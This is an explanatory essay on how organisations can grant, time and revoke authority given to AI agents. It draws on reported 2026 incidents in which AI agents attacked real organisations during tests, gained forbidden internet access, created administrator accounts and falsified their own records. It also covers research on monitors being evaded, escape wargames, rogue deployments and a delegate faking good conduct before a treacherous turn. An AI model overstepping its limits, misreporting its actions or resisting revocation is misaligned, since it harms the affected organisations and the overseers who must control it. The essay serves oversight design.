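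Real incidents suggest models respond better to clear evidence that they should stop than to ambiguous evidence. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, four Claude models attacked real organisations after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later re-ran parts of three of these incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had known its target was a real company but had assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

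Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped on its own during the incident but continued in most of the re-runs. Anthropic found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. The same tendency could lead a delegate to misread an unclear notice that its grant had ended.

A delegate that is willing to stop also needs a way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

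### Whether overseers can see the problem

If a principal can't count on the delegate to stop, the principal needs to be able to tell when to intervene. Developers hope that weaker AI systems can help people supervise stronger ones, an approach called scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works as the capability gap between them grows. AI models played games in which one side, the Guard, tried to catch or contain the other, the Houdini.

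They measured the gap in Elo points, as in chess ratings. If two players' ratings differ by 400 points, the weaker one should win about one game in 11. Each doubling of the odds adds about 120 points.

A model's general ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, and compared these with its general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model was too weak to play properly, rise in a straight line as it became more capable, and level off once there was nothing more to gain. They then used the fitted lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

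| Game | The Guard's job | Success at a 400-point gap | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find the one among them who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% | Covers only one mix of players |
| Debate | Judge which of two debating AIs is right | 51.7% | The debaters might work together to deceive the judge |
| Backdoor Code | Detect malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% | The hidden code is simple and often obvious to people |
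| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | Describing an escape is very different from carrying one out |

Oversight appears to succeed far more often in Debate than in the other games, but a judge who guessed between two debaters would be right half the time. In Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. The Guards started so far behind, though, that oversight still failed about nine times in ten at this capability gap.

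These percentages are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one stronger still, and every check has to succeed. Suppose the task gives the checker a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and skill rises point for point with general ability. A single check on a system 400 points higher would succeed 50% of the time. One intermediate model would raise the chance to about 58%, but ten small steps would lower it to about 31%. If the task gives the checker no advantage, a single check would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Intermediate models therefore can't make up for a task that favours the system being checked.

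The figures are given to more decimal places than the evidence supports. In the Backdoor Code games that Engels and colleagues actually ran, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% success rate depends heavily on the fitted lines. More capable Houdinis were also better at writing code that worked, but not at hiding malicious code. The study is good evidence that the same gap can be manageable in one task and nearly hopeless in another, but it doesn't establish the failure threshold for any real delegate.

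Recent models have also become harder to monitor, but monitoring still catches a good deal. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and defeated the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost immediately, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the three Claude incidents it had studied closely, they caught two and missed the one it considered most worrying. Its separate live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

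An overseer who suspects a problem still has to work out what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The three investigators had around 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

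Some of the agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. A principal deciding whether to revoke a grant would need to know whether its own logs had been falsified.

### How quickly people noticed and acted in 2026

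The published dates show how long some of the steps in a principal's response took. The last row describes tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute:

| Incident in 2026 | Began | Noticed | Halted | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | From 17:37 UTC the same day | 21 July |
| Three Claude incidents | Earliest in April | 23–24 July | All cybersecurity tests stopped on 23 July | 30 July |
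| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | Run had already ended | 9 September |
| Agents in AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | 4 August |

In each case, noticing took much longer than stopping. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack, and then five and a half hours to start ending the test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts, about three months after the earliest of the three incidents. The runs in those incidents had each lasted only 10 to 34 hours. The invented research company was no slower than Anthropic when it took three months to notice its delegate's rented machines.

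The affected organisations did not always notice sooner. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic went looking only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set containing the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

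OpenAI's figure of eleven and a half days also leaves out earlier warnings. An internal team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test. Responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI halted the tests 22 days after that alert, and most of the delay came after people had noticed something.

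OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but this kept them off the internet only briefly. The company resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. For those two days, the company had good reason to think it had dealt with the problem.

After the alert on 19 July, the agents kept gaining access while OpenAI investigated. One created an administrator account 49 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, and the account lasted until responders deleted it about eight hours later. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 such accounts. OpenAI shut down the last related version of the model on 29 July, ten days after the alert, so the five and a half hours measure only how quickly OpenAI began to act.

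Agents can take many actions in that time. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. That is about one every 25 seconds, a rate at which agents could take about 800 actions in five and a half hours.

AI can also speed up the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring helped it detect the attack, and that AI agents then analysed the attackers' actions in hours instead of the usual days. But the first commercial models it tried refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model running on its own machines. A principal that plans to use AI during a revocation could lose hours in the same way unless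 it has tested the models beforehand.

AISI responded fastest. Its *Incident Report* says the team running the test began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes of the alert, and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier, and AISI caught it through general security monitoring because it had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI had previously judged the risk of giving agents open internet access acceptable, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

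Unlike many principals, these organisations employed security specialists, ran the tests on infrastructure they could shut down, and interrupted work that no customer or colleague depended on. A company that relied on its delegate would find it harder to decide to revoke its authority. The sample also leaves out any undiscovered incidents, which would have the longest delays.

A larger collection of cases suggests that the arrangements around an agent matter as much as the agent itself. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 reported incidents involving AI agents and identified 12 ways that interactions with people broke down, including a lack of timely intervention. They found that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does before a person is next involved. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted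 a company founder's production database, and the founder found out only afterwards.

All 12 problems occurred with both closely supervised and more independent agents, so an approval step doesn't guarantee that people will intervene in time. The collection can't show how quickly people typically respond, though, because incident reports seldom record details such as which actions needed approval or what was running in the background.

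### When the delegate is far above human ability

The most direct evidence on the failure threshold comes from METR's study of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. They couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. So the gap was still below the failure threshold for some of the best-equipped principals, if they tried hard. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. An ordinary company probably has a lower threshold.

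The successful shutdowns of 2026 are poor evidence about a delegate far beyond that threshold. The agents in these incidents were trying to complete their assigned tests, not to stay in operation. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four cases, and OpenAI found little sign that its agents had tried to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. A far more capable delegate that wanted to keep its authority could hide its preparations, wait until key staff were away, or make the first alert look routine. The delays in noticing these incidents are therefore closer to a minimum for such a delegate than to an average.

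Good behaviour in the shutdown experiments transfers poorly too, because a model heading for a treacherous turn would also comply while it was weak.

The human delays should carry over better, because people won't think or meet faster when the delegate improves. A delegate working at 50 times human speed would do more than a year and a half of human work in the eleven and a half days that OpenAI took to notice its agents. Staff may also dismiss early warnings because, as in June, the activity looks like a contained problem inside a test.

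The reasoning in the off-switch game applies at any level of capability, but it becomes less reassuring as the delegate improves. A delegate far more capable than humans would be very confident in its plans and would know exactly how often people are wrong. If it deferred to people only because their judgement was useful to it, it would eventually have almost no reason to defer. To stay corrigible, it would need a reason that doesn't weaken as it learns, such as valuing human control for its own sake.

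The oversight games suggest one kind of protection that might survive a large capability gap. Engels and colleagues point out that two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses will always draw, because skill stops helping once both sides play perfectly. Some revocation steps may be similar, since cutting a machine's power stops the software on it, however capable that software is. But a principal can count on this only if the delegate can't run on another machine or influence the person who controls the power, and a more capable delegate is more likely to find a way around both conditions.

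## How to size, time and renew grants of authority

In 2026, organisations usually took much longer to notice a problem than to stop it. A principal therefore has to plan for the months after a grant ends as well as its term. In the research cluster example, the company looked at the capability gap in January, when it made the grant. It should have looked at the gap it expected at the grant's expiry date plus its response time, because a problem could arise just before the grant expired.

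### How long a grant may run

Let M be the margin, meaning the failure threshold divided by the gap on the day of the grant. If the gap doubles every D months and a response takes R months, the window formula gives a limit:

Longest grant = D × log₂(M) − R

With four-month doublings and a six-month response, the grant may run for six months if the margin is 8-fold, or two months if it is 4-fold. If the margin is 4-fold and growth speeds up, so that the gap's first doubling takes four months and its second takes two, the six-month response uses up the whole window. The company then can't safely make any grant that relies on revocation until it can respond faster or something limits the gap's growth.

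| How the gap grows | Margin | Window in months | Longest grant with a six-month response | Longest grant with a two-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 8-fold | 12 | 6 months | 10 months |
| Doubles every four months | 4-fold | 8 | 2 months | 6 months |
| Doubles every two months | 8-fold | 6 | None | 4 months |
| First doubling takes four months, each later one half as long | 8-fold | 7 | 1 month | 5 months |
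| First doubling takes four months, each later one half as long | 4-fold | 6 | None | 4 months |

The rule allows for a full response because a problem can begin on the grant's last day and continue after the grant expires. When the company disabled its delegate's account in October, a training job still started that evening. If nobody had been watching, the company might have taken another three months to notice. A company with good evidence that its expiry procedure leaves nothing running could use the last column, which allows only for taking the cluster back.

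At the cautious doubling time of two months, a company with an 8-fold margin would have to cut its response time to two months to grant authority for even four months. To make the same grant through better defences alone, it would have to quadruple the failure threshold.

Sudden increases in the gap also use up the margin. If the company expects its vendor's next model to double the gap, it should halve M before doing the calculation or end the grant on the day of the upgrade.

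A grant's scope affects its length, because some kinds of authority take longer to revoke. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share and those on the open internet. The organisation can act on the whole system without anyone's help only in the first kind. The company's delegate crossed a similar boundary when it rented outside machines. The company could have forbidden the rental, or allowed it and used a longer response time in the calculation.

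### Expiry by default

The first part of a staged grant is an end date. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an owner who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then lapses without anyone having to act.

For agents that work continuously, *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "standing delegation" that can't be used to act directly and only allows software to issue a short-lived permission for each round of work. The owner can stop new permissions by cancelling the standing delegation, and a stolen permission soon becomes useless. But the software issues each new permission without a person's approval, so the length of the grant depends on when a person next has to decide whether to renew it. If the standing delegation had no end date, the grant would still be open-ended.

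A grant can also expire after a set number of actions. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, use such a limit in their model of authority for AI agents that change, and note that a grant could also have a time limit. Suppose the company allows 9,000 consequential actions over 90 days, expecting about 100 a day. If the delegate becomes ten times as fast, it will use them up in nine days, and the company will have to review the grant.

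Expiry has to cover everything the delegate has started, so the company should have its cloud provider cancel the delegate's reservations on the date the grant expires and refuse any job that relies on the expired grant.

### Fresh approval after a change

The company's approval in January was for a particular model with particular tools and notes. Zhang and Zhang would have each grant list the kinds of change it can survive. If any other kind of change occurs, a monitor outside the agent's control suspends the grant before the next consequential action, even if that action is minor. They describe six overlapping kinds of change, which could affect the cluster like this:

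| What changes | Example on the cluster | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| How the delegate makes choices | The vendor switches the model, or the delegate rewrites its notes | Test it again |
| What it can reach | A new password opens a second network | Recalculate what it can do, then reduce its authority or make a new grant |
| Who works for it | It starts another agent to deal with suppliers | Give that agent less authority, for that job only |
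| The stage of the task | It moves from comparing prices to signing contracts | Require approval for the new stage |
| What influences it | It saves a supplier's email as a standing rule | Record the source and review before high-impact actions |
| What restrains it | Someone weakens the logging | Stop, and let only an outside authority change the controls |

An AI delegate can go from comparing prices to signing contracts without itself changing, so a company that checked only for new models and tools would miss the shift.

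The strictest approach would end the grant whenever anything about the agent changed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes tying an agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change requires a new approval. An agent that saved 200 notes to its memory each day could need 200 daily approvals, and its manager would soon stop reading the requests. A practical system has to decide which notes require a new approval, and it will sometimes be wrong.

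Small changes can also add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether a series of individually permitted changes can take an agent beyond what its principal approved. If each of ten changes widened the gap by 8%, together they would more than double it and shorten the company's window by over four months. The grant should limit the total change as well as each individual change. The survey would also measure how often a system revokes valid grants unnecessarily and how much the extra approvals cost.

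Shajari adds that a grant can become outdated because the world has changed. A trading agent tested in calm markets might deserve less authority in a crash, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. In one of his examples, an order is waiting in a queue when the agent's trading limit falls. The system rejects the order at the last step because its approval predates the change.

The evidence for these designs is still limited. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often their approach would stop harmless work, and Shajari tested his design only in a trading prototype with a simulated broker.

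### Copies and successors share one grant

Approving each successor separately can multiply the delegate's authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each inherits the original permission, together they can spend 200. After ten rounds of doubling, 1,024 agents could together spend 102,400 units, though a reviewer checking any one of them would see the approved 100-unit limit.

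Zhu and Wang's remedy is a shared ledger in which successors divide whatever the original agent has left, and the original loses its authority in the same step that gives them theirs. Revoking the original also cuts off every later generation that depends on it, including copies that were offline at the time. If the company goes back to an older version, that version needs a new approval and doesn't recover money it has already spent.

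The ledger must also track combinations of permissions. If one copy may read confidential files and another may send data outside the company, the two together could leak the files. Zhu and Wang therefore require a permission that covers the whole action, from the file to its destination.

The prototype made the intended decision in all 32 test cases in each of two setups, which is good evidence that the design works as intended. But this evidence, like the revocation method, covers only the routes that the system monitors.

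### A ceiling that good conduct can't raise

Companies often give people more authority after they have done well. Tomašev and colleagues would let AI agents earn standing permissions for routine, easily reversed tasks through, for example, a high enough reputation score. Zhang and Zhang accept that an agent can earn authority gradually, but only up to a ceiling fixed when the principal makes the grant:

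Active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what is in both sets. The system can reduce the agent's authority at any time and can expand it on suitable evidence, but only a new grant can raise the ceiling. The company might start its delegate with 50 machines and set a ceiling of 200. After six good months, the delegate could have all 200. Raising the ceiling to 300 would require a new grant, with a new estimate of the gap.

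The two proposals are compatible if the routine permissions stay below the ceiling. A ceiling is needed because an agent helps to produce its own record. Passing tests and finishing jobs can show that a delegate is competent, but not that it would resist a malicious instruction or hand back the cluster. An agent planning a treacherous turn would have every reason to build an excellent record. Stronger evidence would have to come from something the agent can't control, such as an independent audit or tests it can't run on itself.

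Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if four conditions hold:

- every consequential action goes through the monitor
- the monitor correctly judges the most that each action could do
- any authority the agent passes on stays within a ceiling the user set
- the agent can't alter the monitor

The ceiling works best when the company sets it before the delegate can get around these conditions, and when it limits money, machines and copies. Those limits also slow the growth of the gap. A lower ceiling gives more protection but interrupts more useful work, and Zhang and Zhang leave the choice of level to the principal.

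### Rehearsals and a working alternative

The company can only guess the response time in the formula until it has tried to take the cluster back. In a rehearsal, engineers would remove the delegate's access, run the cluster without the delegate for a day, and search for jobs, accounts and reservations that were still active. If a supplier couldn't confirm that it had cancelled a job, the company should count the rehearsal as a failure.

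That exercise measures how long the work takes, but not how long the company takes to notice a problem, because the company already knows that the delegate is about to lose its access. To measure that, someone could secretly plant a harmless problem, such as a rented machine that no team had asked for. If the staff take three months to find it, better monitoring will help more than a faster shutdown procedure.

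Even after 12 successful rehearsals in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The rehearsals would also show only that the procedure works at the present gap, against a delegate that may not have tried to resist. To make the test harder, another AI could play a delegate that is trying to keep the cluster. The company should keep some details of the procedure from the real delegate, which could also learn from the rehearsals.

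The company also needs a way to do the work without the delegate. It could keep using a simpler scheduling program on a tenth of the machines and have engineers run part of the cluster by hand every month. A second AI system, based on a different model, might be cheaper.

In the earlier example of a company with no alternative left, taking the cluster back cost $4 million, more than the $2 million expected loss from a 10% chance of losing $20 million. If a working alternative had cut that cost to $500,000, the company would take the cluster back and be $1.5 million better off on average. An alternative that cost $300,000 to maintain would pay for itself if the company had at least a one-in-five chance of having to decide whether to take the cluster back. A company that thinks this is much less likely may reasonably choose a cheaper alternative or a smaller grant.

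### Renewing a grant does not restart the clock

If the company makes the six-month grant that the rule allows for an 8-fold margin, the gap will have grown 2.8-fold by the time the grant expires, leaving a 2.8-fold margin. The gap will pass the failure threshold in another six months, which is exactly how long a response takes, so the company can't safely renew. If it had made three two-month grants instead, it would have had to stop renewing on the same date.

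Short grants make the company measure the gap again before the deadline passes, but they don't extend the deadline by themselves. If the gap had only doubled in those six months, and the company expected it to keep growing at that rate, the remaining 4-fold margin would last 12 months, and the company could renew for six months. If the gap had grown as expected, the company could reduce the response time to two months and renew for four months. Alternatively, it could restore the original margin by shrinking the gap or raising the threshold, and then renew for six months.

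The company should start the review early enough to finish before the grant expires. If a decision takes a month, the review of a six-month grant has to begin by month 5. Otherwise the managers may extend the grant for a few weeks while they decide, and end up with the open-ended grant they were trying to avoid. The person deciding should also have evidence beyond the delegate's own reports. Zhu and Wang apply a similar rule to successors, which can't count as independently approved if they control the systems that approve them.

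### What a trial is worth

Keeping a choice open is valuable if the principal might learn something useful. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for decisions such as whether to develop a wild area. Building there destroys the option of preserving it, so the expected benefit must also make up for that loss. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies, which can gain by postponing an investment until they know more.

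For example, suppose that a permanent grant has a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 200. It is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200, or −2, so the company should refuse. It could run a trial instead and make the grant permanent only if nothing went wrong. If the company catches a bad delegate and revokes its authority in time, it loses 5 instead of 200. Let s be the chance that a bad delegate's misalignment shows during the trial, and q the chance that the window has closed by the time the company responds. If the two are independent,

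Value of the trial = −2 + 19.5 × s(1 − q)

The 19.5 is the 195 the company saves by catching a bad delegate, multiplied by the 10% chance of having one. A perfect trial, in which every bad delegate showed itself in time, would be worth 17.5. The trial is better than refusing if s(1 − q) is more than about 10%.

A longer trial gives misalignment more time to show, but it also makes it more likely that the window will close. In this invented case, a bad delegate has a 20% chance of showing itself each month, and the company acts on what it has learned at the end:

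| Length of trial | s | q | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 5% | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 49% | 15% | 6.1 |
| 6 months | 74% | 50% | 5.2 |
| 12 months | 93% | 100% | −2.0 |

The three-month trial is the best of these. The year-long one would almost certainly reveal a bad delegate, but too late for the company to act.

The trial is worth much less if the delegate hides its aims. If s stayed at 5% however long the trial lasted, the trial would be worth about −1 even with no risk of the window closing. The company would do better to refuse, unless it could find tests that a delegate with hidden aims would probably fail. Wrongly dismissing one good delegate in ten would also reduce the trial's value by 1.8.

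Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting also needs some adjustment here, because a government can learn about a wild area while leaving it alone, but a company learns much of what it needs to know about a delegate by giving it some authority. If the company refused every grant, it would keep its options open but wouldn't learn which one to choose. A small grant can be worth making for the information if the company can still revoke the grant.

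### Whether the power to revoke invites conflict

A delegate that expects to lose its authority might act before its principals do. Political scientists have studied the same danger between countries. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is almost always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Freeing Thucydides* summarises James Fearon and Robert Powell's theory that countries fight anyway because they hide or misrepresent how strong and determined they are, and because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

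A shift in power makes the problem of trust worse. Suppose a principal and its delegate are competing for resources worth 100, and a conflict would destroy 20 of them. If the principal has an 80% chance of winning today, fighting is worth 64 to it and 16 to the delegate. Both would be better off if the principal kept 70 and the delegate got 30. But if the odds will be reversed next year, the delegate could then get 64 by fighting, and would have no reason to accept 30. The principal can expect to keep at most 36 if it waits, so it is tempted to fight now for an expected 64. A delegate that understands this has a reason to prepare or to strike first.

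In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks both causes of war are especially likely between people and AI with broadly human capabilities. People struggle to measure what an AI can do and to understand how it works. Goldstein also argues that sudden jumps in capability could keep the two sides from making agreements they could trust.

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose a legal remedy. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model people and a misaligned AI as players who can either attack or ignore each other. An "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, so revoking a delegate's authority could count as one. The numbers show how much each side values the outcome:

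| | The AI attacks | The AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it could have had.

Promising not to switch the AI off wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because people could break the promise later and the AI would know that. Salib and Goldstein also show that the result depends on the exact numbers. With the payoffs above, people could give 1,500 of their 5,000 to an AI that obeyed them. The AI would then do better by obeying than by fighting, and people would still do better than by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, no such deal would work, because the AI would need more than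 1,000 and people would be left with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then trade with people, for example by designing a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In their model, each side gains 3 from each trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, so peaceful trade becomes the better choice as long as each side expects the other to trade too.

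That calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total would be only 3,000, and more trades could not raise it to 5,000. In this model, trade can beat attacking only if each trade has less than a 0.06% chance of being the last. A delegate whose power is growing quickly might expect trade with people to end much sooner.

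Salib and Goldstein accept that rights won't restrain an AI so powerful that it has little to fear from people and little to gain from trading with them. Rights could also help a less powerful AI reach that point by letting it buy computers or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs from investing in weapons and political influence or improving their own abilities without human oversight, and require them to disclose how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation moved an AI toward being ungovernable, even if the violation had done no harm yet. These duties would partly serve the purpose of a ceiling in a staged grant.

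They think it is generally better to grant rights too early than too late. The best objection they see is that early rights might be hard to withdraw once AIs had become part of society. They reply that people would unite against AI rights if an AI did something frightening enough. That might solve the political problem, but it assumes people could still carry out their decision. The revocation window would matter more for rights that let an AI collect resources, because such rights could help close it. *Consider granting AIs freedom* acknowledges that giving AIs the autonomy they ask for in response to signs of misalignment appears risky.

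The threat of conflict is still a good reason to change how principals revoke authority. An expiry date the delegate has known from the start gives it less reason to fight than a sudden shutdown does. The delegate also loses only one limited grant and might receive another. Salib and Goldstein's own argument supports this, because it reduces the incentive to fight by replacing one all-or-nothing contest with many small exchanges.

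A company could also give the delegate a reason to hand the cluster back, for example by promising it some computing time for its own projects whenever a grant ends with nothing left running. This would work only if the delegate wanted the computing time and believed the promise, which the law today would let the company break.

None of this would satisfy a delegate that expected to become much more powerful if it avoided the next review. The danger is greatest at the last renewal before the company loses its ability to revoke the grant, when both sides have the most to gain from acting first. Keeping the gap in power between them steady would remove much of the pressure to act first. A company that can't do this should end the grant well before that renewal, while the delegate still has little chance of resisting successfully.

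### The cost of delay

A company that runs trials and rehearsals may lose customers to one that doesn't. Dixit and Pindyck recognised that fear of being beaten by a rival can make a company invest sooner. In the trial example, refusing the grant was worth zero. If refusing instead cost the company 10 because its customers left, a permanent grant worth −2 would be better than refusing.

The trial can still be better than both. It is worth 19.5 × s(1 − q) more than the permanent grant, so the company should choose it over the permanent grant only if the delay would lose the company less than that. The difference is about 8 for the three-month trial, but it would be less than 1 if the delegate were hiding its aims and had only a 5% chance of being caught. Competition therefore makes a trial hardest to justify when it is least likely to reveal anything. But the permanent grant is no safer in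 that case, so the company should look for a better test or a smaller grant before it gives up on testing.

A company may also ignore losses that fall on other people. Suppose it would bear only 50 of the 200 lost if the delegate went wrong. The permanent grant is then worth 13 to the company, although it is still worth −2 to everyone together. The company would pay less than 2 for the delay of a three-month trial, while society should be willing to pay about 8. Making the company liable for the whole loss would remove this difference, if it could afford to pay, but better forecasts of the delegate's behaviour wouldn't. A waiting period for every developer would also help, because none would lose customers by observing it.

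A government that hurries to hand authority to AI because it fears a rival may give that rival a reason to attack first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's two causes of war, especially the difficulty of making binding agreements, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack before one country develops superintelligence.

Most delegates can start doing useful work long before a trial is over. The research company could let its delegate schedule jobs on the company's own machines from the first day, since an engineer can cancel a badly scheduled job within minutes. It could withhold the powers to rent outside machines, start other agents and hold an administrator's password until it had rehearsed taking them back. This would delay only the powers that would be hardest to recover.
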